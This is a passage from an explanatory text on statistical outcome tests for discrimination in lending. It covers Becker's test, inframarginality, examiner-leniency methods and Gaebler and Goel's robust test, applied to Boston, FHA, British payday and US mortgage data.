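Munnell, Browne and colleagues (1992) examined this for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston in *Mortgage Lending in Boston*. They asked 131 lenders for 38 further pieces of information about their applicants. The final sample had more than 700 Black and Hispanic applicants and 2,300 white ones. Before any adjustment, lenders refused the minority applicants 2.7 times as often as the white ones. Weaker credit histories, larger debts and smaller down payments explained much of this, but after adjusting for them the ratio was still about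 1.6. Lenders refused 11% of white applicants, and the study estimated that they would refuse 17% of minority applicants with the same characteristics.

Lenders approved 97% of minority applicants with flawless records. But fewer than a fifth of borrowers had such records, and Munnell and colleagues concluded that lenders were more willing to overlook flaws in white applicants' records.

In January 1993 Peter Brimelow and Leslie Spencer argued in *Forbes* that the study's data disproved this conclusion, because foreclosure rates were similar in Boston's white and minority neighbourhoods. Becker's column appeared that April.

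Browne and Tootell replied that the foreclosure table could not support the argument. It did not record the owners' race, and it included people who had lost several properties. More than half of the minority applicants in the study were planning to buy in mostly white areas, so a neighbourhood's foreclosure rate was a poor measure of how minority borrowers had fared.

Tootell also used the Boston data to compare applicants' estimated risk and found that a much larger share of minority applicants than of white applicants was at the risky end. If lenders applied the same cut-off to both groups, one would therefore expect minority borrowers to default more often. If the foreclosure figures had really shown equal default rates by race, that would have been a reason to suspect that lenders held minority applicants to a higher standard, subject to the condition on the two groups' scores described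 above.

In *Mortgage Discrimination and FHA Loan Performance* (1996), Berkovec, Canner and colleagues made the most careful attempt to repair Becker's test. They accepted that average default rates can mislead, a point they credit to Peterson and to a 1995 article by Michael Ferguson and Stephen Peters, so they compared borrowers who looked alike in the data.

They reasoned that a lender knows more about an applicant than the researcher does. They wrote creditworthiness as C = Xβ + ε, where Xβ is the part the researcher can calculate from recorded characteristics X, and ε is the part only the lender can see. If the lender requires a higher C from Black applicants, a Black applicant needs a higher ε than a white applicant with the same X to get the loan. So if lenders discriminate in this way, Black borrowers should default less often than white borrowers with the same X.

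Berkovec and colleagues studied nearly 220,000 mortgages made from 1987 to 1989 and insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which mostly serves riskier borrowers. They counted a loan as a default if, by early 1993, it had ended in foreclosure or the borrower had given up the house to avoid one. For loans made in 1987, 9.0% of Black borrowers and 4.3% of white borrowers had defaulted. Adjusting for about 100 characteristics of the loan, borrower and neighbourhood reduced the difference from 4.7 percentage points to about 2. The adjusted odds of default were about 40% higher for Black borrowers in the 1987 and 1988 loans, and about 90% higher in the 1989 loans.

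The model predicted the opposite result under discrimination. The researchers estimated that the lack of credit history in the data could have inflated the effect of race by as much as 40%, but not reversed it.

HUD's journal *Cityscape* published the study in February 1996 with several replies. The editor, Michael Stegman, said the question was whether research on default rates "convincingly" proved the absence of racial discrimination (Stegman, *From the Editor*).

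Yinger mainly objected that even the lender cannot see some risks, such as whether a borrower has relatives who could help with payments in a bad year. If Black borrowers on average have less of this support, they can default more often than white borrowers with the same records, even when lenders hold them to a higher standard.

Galster found a dilemma in the method, which works only if the lender knows things that the researcher does not. Suppose a researcher had the example lender's exact scores and compared the groups at each score. At both 0.85 and 0.95, the two groups would repay at the same rate whether group 2's cut-off was 0.75 or 0.85, so the adjusted difference would be zero with or without discrimination. If the researcher instead adjusted for nothing, the result would be the simple comparison of averages, which inframarginality distorts. The same weakness affects R Street's advice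 to treat equal risk-adjusted default rates as a sign that there is no problem, because the comparison can reveal less as the adjustment improves.

Ross (1996), in *Flaws in the Use of Loan Defaults*, added that many defaults result from events after approval, such as unemployment or falling house prices. If the traits that only the lender sees have little effect on default, holding Black applicants to a higher standard on those traits will hardly change their default rate. Ross also considered lenders who practise statistical discrimination by raising the standard for Black applicants just enough to offset their unobserved risks. Under his assumptions, the higher standard lowers defaults among accepted Black borrowers by less than the unobserved risks raise them, so these borrowers would still default more often. Their higher default rate could hide any further prejudice.

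In *Response to Critiques of "Mortgage Discrimination and FHA Loan Performance"* (1996), Berkovec and colleagues answered Galster that a researcher who knew everything the lender knew would not need their test, because they could just compare the weakest accepted applicants in each group. They also argued that missing variables are as much of a problem for studies of refusals as for studies of default. Missing variables tend to hide discrimination in a study of default and exaggerate it in a study of refusals.

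They also argued that if lenders were more patient with white borrowers before foreclosing, the white borrowers who defaulted anyway should be the worst cases and cause larger losses. In the FHA data, losses were larger on Black borrowers' defaults. This weakens Yinger's suggestion but does not rule it out. As Ross pointed out, the comparison adjusted only for what lenders knew at approval, but lenders decide whether to foreclose using what they have learned since.

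Berkovec and colleagues agreed that they had not proved the absence of discrimination. They described their result as evidence against the combined claim that lenders discriminated and that Black and white borrowers whom lenders judged equally creditworthy were equally likely to repay. Either part of that claim could be true if the other was false. Even so, they concluded that missing variables and differences in risk, rather than systematic racial bias, were the main reasons for the disparities in lending.

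In *Rejoinder to Berkovec, Canner, Gabriel, and Hannan* (1996), the critics Ross, Galster and Yinger rejected that last step. They argued that the data showed only that discrimination, whatever its cause, had not made Black borrowers a select enough group to offset the other reasons for their higher default rate. Theirs is the better reading, because in the example the lender that refuses half of group 2's applicants at 0.75 is plainly discriminating, and group 2 still defaults more often. Quigley observed that the FHA result was consistent with equal standards, a higher standard for Black borrowers, or even a higher standard for white ones.

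Berkovec and colleagues were right that a missing variable could look like discrimination in the Boston study, and Ross and colleagues conceded this. But the Boston study had the advantages of including credit history and of having to account only for what the lender could see, because a lender cannot legally refuse someone for unobserved risks associated with their race. A default study also has to account for risks the lender could not see. However, the Boston study could not separate prejudice from statistical discrimination, since both lead to more refusals.

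Better data might have narrowed the disagreement. According to Ross, no mortgage dataset at the time included both refused applications and the outcomes of approved loans, so nobody could estimate how strongly default was related to the traits that only lenders saw.

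## Tests that try to repair the comparison

Becker's test compares the average borrower in each group, but a double standard affects only applicants near the cut-off. Researchers have tried to repair the test in three ways. One is to find the borrowers at the cut-off and compare only those. Another is to estimate each group's cut-off with a statistical model. The third is to keep comparing averages, but to conclude that a group faces a higher bar only if its repayment rate is higher and its acceptance rate is lower.

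### Finding the borrowers at the cut-off

Suppose the lender in the example with 2,000 applicants has two loan examiners, and each receives 1,000 randomly chosen applicants from each group. The lenient examiner accepts applicants with a repayment probability of 0.75 or more, and the strict one requires 0.85. Both see nearly the same mix of people, so the lenient examiner's extra loans go to marginal borrowers, the kind of applicant the strict one rejects.

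| | Group 1 | Group 2, same cut-offs | Group 2, higher cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict examiner: loans made | 700 | 300 | 100 |
| Strict examiner: loans repaid | 635 | 265 | 95 |
| Lenient examiner: loans made | 860 | 540 | 300 |
| Lenient examiner: loans repaid | 755 | 445 | 265 |
| Extra loans | 160 | 240 | 200 |
| Extra loans repaid | 120 | 180 | 170 |
| **Repayment rate on extra loans** | **75%** | **75%** | **85%** |

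In the last column, the examiners apply a double standard, with cut-offs of 0.85 and 0.95 for group 2. The marginal repayment rate for each group is

(R_lenient − R_strict) / (A_lenient − A_strict),

where A is the share of applicants the examiner accepts and R is the share who get a loan and repay it. For group 1 this is (0.755 − 0.635) / (0.86 − 0.70) = 0.75. A rejected applicant adds nothing to R whether or not that person would have repaid, so the missing outcomes do not matter. When both groups face the same cut-offs, the marginal rates are equal, even though the lenient examiner's average borrowers repay at 87.8% and 82.4%. When group 2 faces higher cut-offs, the marginal rates differ by 10 percentage points, in the right direction.

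Economists call this an instrumental-variable method. It assumes that examiners influence repayment only by accepting or rejecting applicants. If lenient examiners also gave borrowers more time to pay, the calculation would mix the effect of the extra time with the effect of acceptance.

It also requires the lenient examiner to accept everyone the strict one would accept. Suppose both groups face the same cut-offs, but the lenient examiner turns away 40 group 2 applicants who each have a 0.95 chance of repaying. That examiner now makes 500 loans to group 2, of which 407 are good, and the marginal rate is 142/200 = 71%. Group 2 appears to face a lower bar than group 1, although the lenient examiner is refusing some of group 2's best applicants.

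The examiners' cut-offs must also be close together. If the strict examiner accepted only applicants at 0.95, the extra loans would include people at both 0.85 and 0.75. The marginal rates would then be 81.5% for group 1 and 79.5% for group 2, and inframarginality would again be a problem, though a smaller one.

The method needs a lot of data because it relies on the few applicants examiners disagree about. In the example, the 10-point gap would have a standard error of about 8 points, even though the examiners see 4,000 people in total.

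### Immigrants and older applicants at a British lender

Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending*, applied this method to a UK company that makes small, expensive loans to people with poor credit. First loans averaged about £290 at 663% annual interest, and 35% ended in default.

The company's 24 branches assigned first-time applicants to examiners by blind rotation. The examiner checked the applicant's credit history, asked about income and work, and decided on the spot whether to lend. Examiners had no say over the amount, the interest rate or the repayment schedule, and the law forbade them to advise applicants, so they had little opportunity to affect repayment except by approving or rejecting the loan.

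The data cover 45,507 applications and 254 examiners between 2012 and 2014. After adjusting for branch, month and nationality, an applicant assigned to the most lenient examiner was 36 percentage points more likely to get a loan than one assigned to the strictest. Lenient and strict examiners saw applicants with similar recorded characteristics, as expected with random assignment.

Dobbie and colleagues measured long-run profit as everything a borrower paid the company, on the first loan and any later ones, minus everything the company lent. They then compared marginal borrowers in three pairs of groups:

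| Marginal borrowers | Difference in long-run profit (standard error) | Difference in default on the first loan (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Immigrants compared with native-born | +£570 (£173) | −2.5 points (11.4) |
| Older compared with younger | +£348 (£163) | −14.4 points (10.4) |
| Women compared with men | −£10 (£128) | −8.3 points (11.9) |

The company earned £197 from a marginal native-born borrower and almost four times as much from a marginal immigrant. By Becker's reasoning, examiners held both immigrants and older applicants to a higher standard. The evidence is stronger for immigrants, with a 95% confidence interval for the difference in profit of about £230 to £910, compared with £28 to £668 for older applicants.

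A comparison of average borrowers would have missed most of this, giving gaps of only £102 for immigrants and £88 for older applicants. It also suggests a bias against women that does not appear among marginal borrowers.

None of the differences in default is statistically significant. Dobbie and colleagues conclude that examiners' decisions were unbiased with respect to default, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish this. Marginal immigrants' default rate could be anywhere from 25 percentage points lower than that of native-born borrowers to 20 points higher. For older applicants, the range is from 35 points lower to 6 points higher, so examiners could have held them to a substantially different standard.

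### Why profit and default gave different answers

Dobbie and colleagues attribute the difference to the way the company paid its examiners. Examiners' bonuses rose with the number of loans they made and fell with the number that defaulted in the first few months. But most of the company's profit came later, from borrowers who topped up their loans over the next year or two. Repayment of the original loan explained only about a quarter of the variation in long-run profit. The company would have had difficulty paying examiners for long-run results, since 62% of them left within six months.

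In their model, an examiner approves a loan if

b × β × (expected long-run profit) ≥ t,

where b is the bonus rate and t is what approving a loan costs the examiner. The factor β converts long-run profit into the early results that count towards the bonus, and it can differ between groups. The lowest profit at which the examiner will lend is t / (bβ). If β is half as large for immigrants as for native-born applicants, immigrants have to promise twice as much profit to get a loan. This happens even if the examiner has no prejudice and judges everyone's risk correctly.

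Two further results support this explanation. Among applicants with the same predicted risk of default, predicted profit was £38 higher for immigrants than for native-born applicants and £24 higher for older applicants than for younger ones. These differences are much smaller than those among marginal borrowers, so the bonus can explain all of the bias only if the predictions understate the differences in profit or those differences are much larger near the cut-off.

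The researchers also divided examiners into fifths by leniency to test how well the examiners chose whom to reject. The second most lenient fifth had an approval rate 8.5 percentage points lower than the most lenient fifth, which reduced the default rate by 2.3 points but also reduced profit by £29 per applicant. A machine-learning model that rejected the same number of people could have reduced the default rate by 4.8 points, or raised profit by £38 per applicant if it ranked people by profit. The examiners were therefore about half as good as the model at avoiding defaults, and worse than chance at choosing profitable borrowers.

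The comparison of immigrants with native-born applicants has a weakness because the company sent immigrants only to examiners who shared their background, while native-born applicants could get any examiner in the branch. If the examiners who saw immigrants were stricter with everyone, marginal immigrants would be more profitable even if each examiner held both groups to the same standard. Dobbie and colleagues found that each examiner had a similar weight in the estimates for both groups, which makes this problem less likely.

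The company's profit came from borrowers, who paid very high interest rates. The results suggest that examiners turned away immigrants whose loans would have been profitable, but they do not show whether those immigrants would have been better off with the loans.

### What a gap at the margin proves

Even a perfect comparison of marginal borrowers can mislead if the lender considers anything besides the outcome that the researcher measures. Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2024) show in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* that outcome tests are logically invalid under the generalized Roy model, which allows other considerations to affect the decision. The tests need the more restrictive extended Roy model, which ties the decision more tightly to the outcome.

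Suppose a lender wants to keep its existing customers, so it accepts them if their repayment probability is at least 0.75 but requires at least 0.85 from new customers, whatever their group. Existing customers make up 80% of group 1's marginal applicants and 20% of group 2's. The marginal repayment rates are then 77% for group 1 and 83% for group 2. The test indicates a double standard against group 2, although the lender applies the same two thresholds to both groups.

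The test can also miss a double standard. Suppose the shares are reversed, so that most of group 2's marginal applicants are existing customers, and the lender raises both of group 2's cut-offs by 5 points. Group 1's marginal borrowers repay at 83% and group 2's at 82%, so group 2 seems to face a slightly lower cut-off, although it faces a higher one in both categories.

Hull, in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, avoids some of this difficulty by giving the test a narrower meaning. Hull defines racial bias as a departure from accurate statistical discrimination. Under this definition, a gap at the margin shows that the decision-maker is not ranking people by an accurate prediction of the outcome it is supposed to consider. The lender that favours existing customers fits this description because it does not rank applicants by repayment alone.

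On this reading, the British study shows that examiners did not rank applicants by accurate predictions of profit, which fits the explanation based on their bonus. Dobbie and colleagues call this bias because they apply the word to any difference in outcomes at the margin, whatever its cause. Someone who reserves the word for hostility or false stereotypes could accept their figures without calling the result bias.

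The method requires a lender that randomly assigns applications to many examiners, gives them discretion, and records who decided each case. A fully automated lender has no examiners to compare, but an auditor with access to its scores could look directly at borrowers just above the cut-off. Researchers have also looked for marginal borrowers among people who applied to several lenders.

### Estimating the cut-offs with a model

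Simoiu and colleagues developed the threshold test, which needs no random assignment. It uses each group's acceptance rate and the repayment rate among those accepted. If a lender accepts few people from a group, either the cut-off is high or the applicants are weak. Borrowers should repay at a higher rate in the first case than in the second, so the two rates together give some information about which explanation is right.

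The analyst assumes that repayment probabilities in each group follow a curve of a certain general shape, then estimates the curve and the cut-off together. The method is Bayesian, so the analyst starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown and uses the data to narrow it. The model is also hierarchical, which lets data from one place inform the estimates for another. Simoiu and colleagues used it on police searches, where the cut-off is how likely an officer must judge a search to be to find something illegal before carrying it out.

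Different combinations of curve and cut-off can produce the same records. When group 2 faces a cut-off of 0.85 in the example, the lender accepts 300 of its 1,000 applicants, 100 at 0.95 and 200 at 0.85, and 265 of the 300 repay. The lender's records would be identical if it had used a cut-off of 0.75 and accepted 200 people at 0.95, nobody at 0.85 and 100 at 0.75, because 190 + 75 = 265 people would repay. Group 2 faces a higher cut-off than group 1 only in the first case.

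An analyst who assumes a smooth curve with a single peak will rule out the second possibility, because it has a gap at 0.85. The assumption may be reasonable, but the conclusion then comes from the assumption rather than the data. In *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018), Corbett-Davies, Goel and others acknowledge that the test's results are determined partly by the assumed starting ranges and the structure of the model, "not by the data alone".

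An auditor with detailed records of each applicant can instead estimate everyone's risk and compare the groups' acceptance rates among people with the same estimated risk. Gaebler and Goel consider this effective when the data are detailed enough, but few auditors have such data.

### Combining acceptance and repayment rates

Gaebler and Goel use the same two rates as the threshold test but do not try to estimate the cut-offs. Their robust outcome test concludes that a group faces a higher bar only if both of these are true:

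1. The lender accepts a smaller share of that group's applicants.
2. The group's accepted applicants repay at a higher rate.

If one group has both the higher acceptance rate and the higher repayment rate, the test is inconclusive.

Its key assumption is the monotone likelihood ratio property. Let r be an applicant's probability of repaying, given everything the lender knows, and let f₁(r) and f₂(r) be the densities of r in the two groups, which describe how common each probability is. The property holds if the ratio f₁(r) / f₂(r) moves in only one direction as r rises. The example satisfies this condition, and Quigley's argument about equal default rates also depends on it.

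The proof starts by supposing that the test has flagged group 2 wrongly, so that its cut-off is the same as group 1's or lower. The property leaves two cases:

- **Group 2's applicants are the better risks.** A larger share of them would be above any common cut-off, and a lower cut-off would let in even more. The lender would therefore accept group 2 at least as often as group 1, so the first condition could not hold.
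- **Group 2's applicants are the worse risks.** Above any common cut-off they would repay at a rate no higher than group 1's, and a lower cut-off would reduce their rate further. The second condition could not hold.

In each case one of the two conditions fails, so if both conditions hold, group 2's cut-off must be higher. The analyst does not need to know which group has the better risks. The theorem also applies when the outcome is an amount of money, such as the return on a loan, and when a lender's chance of accepting someone rises gradually with r instead of jumping at a cut-off.

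The example can be used to compare the robust test with Becker's under several lending policies:

| Group 1's cut-off | Group 2's cut-off | Acceptance rates | Repayment rates | Becker's test: higher bar for | Robust test: higher bar for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 86%, 54% | 87.8%, 82.4% | Group 1 (wrong) | Inconclusive |
| 0.75 | 0.75, but half of those at 0.75 refused | 86%, 42% | 87.8%, 84.5% | Group 1 (wrong) | Inconclusive |
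| 0.75 | 0.85 | 86%, 30% | 87.8%, 88.3% | Group 2 (right) | Group 2 (right) |
| 0.85 | 0.75 | 70%, 54% | 90.7%, 82.4% | Group 1 (right) | Inconclusive |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 40%, 54% | 95.0%, 82.4% | Group 1 (right) | Group 1 (right) |

The robust test never identifies the wrong group here, but it misses two of the four double standards. When the lender raises group 1's cut-off to 0.85, it refuses 160 people in group 1 whom it would have accepted if they were in group 2. The test cannot detect this because group 1 has so many strong applicants that its acceptance rate is still higher than group 2's. Gaebler and Goel acknowledge that the test often misses small or moderate double standards when base rates differ a lot.

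The table also does not account for sampling error. When group 2 faces a cut-off of 0.85, its repayment rate is only half a percentage point higher than group 1's. Gaebler and Goel suggest testing each of the two conditions separately and using the larger p-value. That p-value is about 0.40 here, so the result is inconclusive. If the rates stayed the same, the lender would need about 43 times as many applicants for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

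### How well the assumption holds

Gaebler and Goel checked the assumption in four settings: online loan applications, bail decisions, police searches of pedestrians in New York, and law school admissions. For lending, they trained a model on about 260,000 borrowers to predict default, then used it to estimate the risk of 130,000 later applicants. They compared Black and Hispanic people with white people, and the ratio moved in roughly one direction in every setting.

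They then simulated decisions in each setting, using almost every combination of cut-offs for the two groups. When the cut-offs were the same, the robust test was nearly always inconclusive, as it should be. When it indicated discrimination against a group, it was nearly always right. Becker's test often indicated discrimination when there was none, or indicated it against the group that the simulated decision-maker was favouring. The robust test was inconclusive most often for law school admissions, where the groups' base rates differed most.

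These simulations are good evidence that small violations of the assumption do little harm. But they treat the estimated risks as the true ones, and the estimates for people like those the lender had always rejected are extrapolated from borrowers. A larger violation among such people could go unnoticed.

Gaebler and Goel, in *Supporting Information for A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, give a case where the test fails. A lender accepts everyone with at least a 50% chance of repaying, whatever their group. It accepts 38% of one group, of whom 67% repay, and 50% of the other, of whom 62% repay. The test wrongly indicates that the first group faces a higher bar. That group's probabilities of repayment are more spread out, so the lender can more easily tell its good risks from its bad ones. The test makes the same error with groups W and B, described under Quigley's argument.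 The lender applies one cut-off to both and accepts 10% of B and 60% of W, but B's accepted applicants repay at the higher rate.

Less precise information about one group can cause the same mistake. If the lender in the example can't tell group 2's applicants at 0.75 from those at 0.60, it rejects both, so group 2 has the lower acceptance rate and the higher repayment rate. The robust test then indicates a higher cut-off for group 2, even though the lender uses the same one for everyone.

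An auditor might still want to know about such a case. Gaebler and Goel suggest that if the assumption fails, decision-makers may be ignoring useful information to hide discrimination, as lenders did when they refused loans based on an applicant's neighbourhood. But a lender may simply have poor data on one group, and the test can't distinguish between these explanations.

A correct result also doesn't show whether the lender intended to discriminate. If a lender applies one cut-off to scores that are too low for group 2, applicants in group 2 need a higher true probability of repayment to be accepted. Gaebler and Goel count this as discrimination whether or not anyone intended it.

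The 2025 published version also corrects a technical claim. In their 2024 preprint, Gaebler and Goel wrote that the assumption holds if both groups' risks follow beta distributions, a common family of curves for probabilities, with the same variance. But beta curves with parameters (2, 2) and (1.76, 0.44) both have a variance of 0.05, and their ratio rises and then falls, so equal variance is not enough. The published version instead requires the two parameters to have the same sum in each group, which rules out such cases.

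### Police searches and peer review

Gaebler and Goel applied the robust test to 2.8 million stops by 56 Californian law enforcement agencies in 2022. Discrimination in searches means setting a *lower* bar for searching a group, so the test flags an agency if it searches the group more often and those searches find illegal items less often. It flagged 33 agencies for discrimination against Black people and 32 for discrimination against Hispanic people, and was inconclusive for nearly all the others. Becker's test would have suggested that about a third of the agencies discriminated against white people compared with Black people. The Californian records were too incomplete to check the assumption directly, so its plausibility depends on the pattern in the New York data.

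Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, adapted the test to ICLR, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. They studied 10,416 papers from 2019 to 2025 with review scores near the acceptance threshold. Unlike a lender, they could follow many of the rejected cases, since most of those papers later appeared elsewhere.

The conference accepted papers with no author from a top-25 institution 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less often than other papers with the same review scores. If the conference had held these papers to a higher standard, the accepted ones should have received more citations, but they received fewer. The test therefore provided no evidence of a higher standard. Accepted papers from outside Western, rich and democratic countries received more citations than others with the same scores. Under Becker's test, this would indicate discrimination,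 but the conference had not accepted such papers less often.

Ibrahim and colleagues describe their method as "inspired by" the robust test rather than a direct application of it, because they compared acceptance rates at equal review scores and used citations as a substitute for quality. They also warn that their result does not rule out discrimination by the conference. Review is supposed to be anonymous, but authors may post their papers online beforehand. Among papers posted this way, those without an author from a top institution were accepted 3.4 percentage points less often than those with one. Among the other papers, the gap was 0.2 points. The people making the final decisions may have treated a famous institution as a sign of quality, which is a form of statistical discrimination that an outcome test may not detect.

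## What US mortgage and online loan data show

US lenders refuse Black mortgage applicants more often than white ones, and the Black applicants they accept default more often. Economists knew both facts in the 1990s but disagreed about how to interpret them. Two studies from 2025 use much better data. Elzayn and colleagues linked mortgage applications from across the country to later repayment. Coots and colleagues had every repayment on an online platform's loans and the information the platform used to estimate each applicant's risk.

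### Default rates on 39 million mortgages

Elzayn and colleagues matched federal records of mortgage applications to McDash, a commercial database that follows monthly payments on about two-thirds of US mortgages. They matched loans by date, amount, ZIP code and loan type and kept only those with a single possible match. After removing unusual loans and likely errors, they had 39.3 million mortgages made from 2004 to 2021. They counted a loan as a default if the borrower fell at least 90 days late in the first 24 months.

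| Group | Loans | Default rate | Median income | Median credit score | Median loan as share of home value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.5 million | 1.8% | $105,000 | 765 | 75% |
| White | 31.1 million | 2.3% | $80,000 | 751 | 79% |
| Hispanic | 3.2 million | 5.5% | $65,000 | 717 | 82% |
| Black | 2.6 million | 8.3% | $64,000 | 694 | 89% |

The last two columns cover only loans from 2018 onwards.

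The repayment rate was 91.7% for Black borrowers and 97.7% for white borrowers, a gap of 6 percentage points. With this many loans, the standard error is about 0.02 points, so the mortgage market as a whole clearly fails predictive parity.

The gap depends heavily on when lenders made the loans. It ranged from 2 to 13 points over the period and widened sharply in the 2007–2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. This could happen even if lenders kept the same standards, because job losses and falling house prices can come after approval. An auditor looking at a single year could find a gap several times larger or smaller than in another year, however many loans the data contained.

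Under Becker's test, these default rates would be a sign that lenders hold white applicants to a higher standard. Gaebler and Goel's robust test is inconclusive because white applicants have higher rates of both acceptance and repayment.

From 2018 to 2021, Black applicants had higher denial rates and Black borrowers had higher default rates in every state and in Washington, D.C. States with wider gaps in denials also tended to have wider gaps in defaults, with a correlation of 0.66. If lenders in some states denied more Black applicants because they held them to a stricter standard, the Black applicants they accepted should have been less likely to default, and the default gap in those states should have been narrower. The pattern fits better with differences between states in applicants' risk, but this is weak evidence because states differ in many other ways.

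### Borrowers with the same credit score

Black borrowers have lower credit scores on average, which explains some of the gap in default rates. Researchers can test whether it explains the whole gap by comparing borrowers with the same score.

In its 2007 report, the Federal Reserve compared credit scores across racial and ethnic groups, using credit records from June 2003 and December 2004. It converted the scores to population percentiles, so 50 is the median. The average was 54.8 for Asian people, 54.0 for non-Hispanic white people, 38.2 for Hispanic people and 25.6 for Black people.

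The researchers calculated how often people of all races at each score fell seriously behind on their debts, then used these rates to predict how each group would do. Of the Black people who opened new accounts, 21.7% fell seriously behind on one of them, compared with a predicted 18.3%. On a broader measure that also covered older accounts, collection agencies and public records, the actual rate was 65.9% and the predicted rate was 60.3%. The average at each score includes Black people, so the difference between them and everyone else with the same score was larger than the difference between the actual and predicted rates.

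Recent immigrants, by contrast, did better than their scores predicted. On one measure of new accounts, their rate of serious delinquency was more than 25% below the prediction. Asian and married people also did better than predicted, while single people did worse.

The type of loan, the lender and the interest rate together explained almost none of the difference in repayment between Black and white borrowers. Worse loans were a possible explanation because Black borrowers paid higher interest rates than white borrowers with similar scores, and higher payments can cause default. The researchers could test this explanation only partly because they could not calculate interest rates for credit cards.

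*Classification* uses the same data and describes the groups' repayment curves as reasonably well aligned. The two descriptions are compatible because a gap of 3 or 4 points is hard to see on a graph that runs from 0 to 100%, but is large compared with a default rate of 18%.

One reason for the miscalibration may be that the scores did not meet Liu and colleagues' condition that a model's inputs roughly reveal each person's group. The Federal Reserve found that few items in credit records were correlated with race, and when it rebuilt its own scoring model using people of a single race, the scores hardly changed. This is reassuring in that the inputs were not standing in for race, but it also means the model had little ability to detect differences in repayment between people of different races with similar credit records.

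Elzayn and colleagues found the same pattern in mortgages, with Black borrowers defaulting more often than white borrowers at every credit score. Mortgage lenders consider much more than the credit score, and Black borrowers typically made smaller down payments. The researchers therefore trained a machine-learning model on credit score, income, debts, down payment, loan type and other characteristics, but not race. The model underestimated Black borrowers' risk by about as much as the credit score alone did.

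A two-year default rate takes two years to observe, so a lender judging applicants in 2017 could learn only from loans made in 2014 or earlier. A model trained on the 2014 loans predicted too few defaults in 2017 for borrowers in general, so some of its error was unrelated to race. But the error was larger for Black borrowers.

### Applicants with one approval and one denial

This miscalibration makes it difficult to find borrowers at the cut-off. If a researcher picks Black and white borrowers with the same estimated risk, the Black borrowers will tend to be riskier than estimated, so the comparison will be wrong.

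Elzayn and colleagues instead looked for people who sent nearly identical applications to more than one lender. If one lender approved an applicant and another refused, the applicant was probably borderline. Dobbie and colleagues had used disagreements between examiners at one company in a similar way.

The application records do not identify people, so the researchers used an algorithm to group nearly identical applications. They checked the groups using the fact that nobody can take out two first mortgages on the same property. If lenders approve two applications from one person, at most one can become a loan, whereas two different people would usually both take their loans. Among pairs where lenders approved both applications, the share with two loans therefore indicates how often the algorithm mistook two people for one. The researchers estimate that more than 92% of their groups represent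 a single person.

Among applicants with one approval and one denial who then took out a mortgage, Black and Hispanic borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers. Under Becker's theory, they would default less often if lenders held them to a higher standard, so this result suggests that the standard for them was slightly lower. From 2018 to 2021, the result for Black borrowers held in all but one of the 29 states examined, although some of these states may have had as few as five Black defaulters in the sample.

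The researchers offer three explanations. Lenders may have been trying to approve more minority borrowers, sometimes under public programmes. They may have relied on models that underestimate Black applicants' risk, as the researchers' own model did. Or they may have considered something besides default, such as how profitable a loan would be.

Differences between lenders are another possibility. If all lenders use the same cut-off and disagree only by chance about applicants exactly at it, the marginal borrowers in each group should default at the same rate. But some lenders are stricter than others. Suppose each of the 2,000 applicants in the earlier example applies to two lenders. The strict lender accepts anyone with a repayment probability of at least 0.85, while the lenient one accepts anyone at 0.60 or above, perhaps because the government insures its loans. Neither considers the applicant's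 group, and everyone with at least one approval takes a loan.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by both lenders | 700 | 300 |
| Approved by the lenient lender only | 260 | 500 |
| Repayment rate of those with one approval | 69.2% | 67.2% |
| Approved by both, among borrowers who repay | 77.9% | 44.1% |
| Approved by both, among borrowers who default | 44.8% | 17.6% |

Borrowers with one approval have a repayment probability of either 0.60 or 0.75, and a larger share of those in group 2 are at 0.60. Group 2's one-approval borrowers therefore default 2 percentage points more often than group 1's, even though both lenders treat the groups alike. Inframarginality has a much smaller effect here than in a comparison of all borrowers, but it could still produce a small gap like the one in the mortgage data. Such a gap could also arise if Black applicants were more likely to apply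 to lenient lenders.

### Approval among those who repaid

Multiple applications also give some information about error rates, which a single lender cannot calculate. Elzayn and colleagues divided people who had applied more than once and received a mortgage in 2018–2021 into those who repaid and those who defaulted. They then counted how many in each group were approved by every lender they applied to.

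Among people who repaid, Black applicants were 6 percentage points less likely than white applicants to have had all their applications approved. Among people who defaulted, about 15% of both Black and white applicants had all their applications approved. On this measure, Black applicants who repaid were closer to white applicants who defaulted than to white applicants who repaid.

The two hypothetical lenders in the table above hold everyone to the same standards but produce a gap much larger than 6 points, 77.9% against 44.1%, because good applicants in group 2 are more often near the borderline, where a strict lender will refuse them. The 6-point gap therefore doesn't prove that lenders were harder on good Black applicants.

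The equality among defaulters is harder to reconcile with lenders applying the same standard to both groups. Under the same standard, defaulters from a group with more applicants near the borderline should also be approved less often, as in the last row of the table. In the mortgage data, Black defaulters were approved about as often as white defaulters. Like the result for marginal borrowers, this suggests that lenders did not require a lower risk of default from Black applicants.

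These figures leave out people who applied only once and people whom every lender refused. An applicant who would have repaid but whom lenders always turned down never got a mortgage, so the figures don't count that person as a good applicant. The true gap among people who would have repaid could therefore be wider or narrower than 6 points.

### Why the same market passes some tests and fails others

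Elzayn and colleagues compared their results with what they would expect if every lender approved applicants below a single level of default risk, whatever their race.

| Comparison of Black and white applicants | Result | Expected under one cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Denial rates | Higher for Black applicants | Unequal |
| Default rates, all borrowers | Higher for Black borrowers | Unequal |
| Default rates, one approval and one denial | Higher for Black borrowers | Equal |
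| All applications approved, among those who repaid | 6 points lower for Black applicants | Unequal |
| All applications approved, among those who defaulted | About equal | Unequal |
| Denial rates for similar applications | Higher for Black applicants | Unequal |
| Share of approvals compared with share of lowest-risk applicants | Slightly high for Black applicants | Unequal |

Lenders would fail most of these tests even if they used a single cut-off on default risk, so a failure is weak evidence about their lending standards. Only the results in the third and fifth rows do not fit a single cut-off, and the researchers conclude from them that lenders were not using one.

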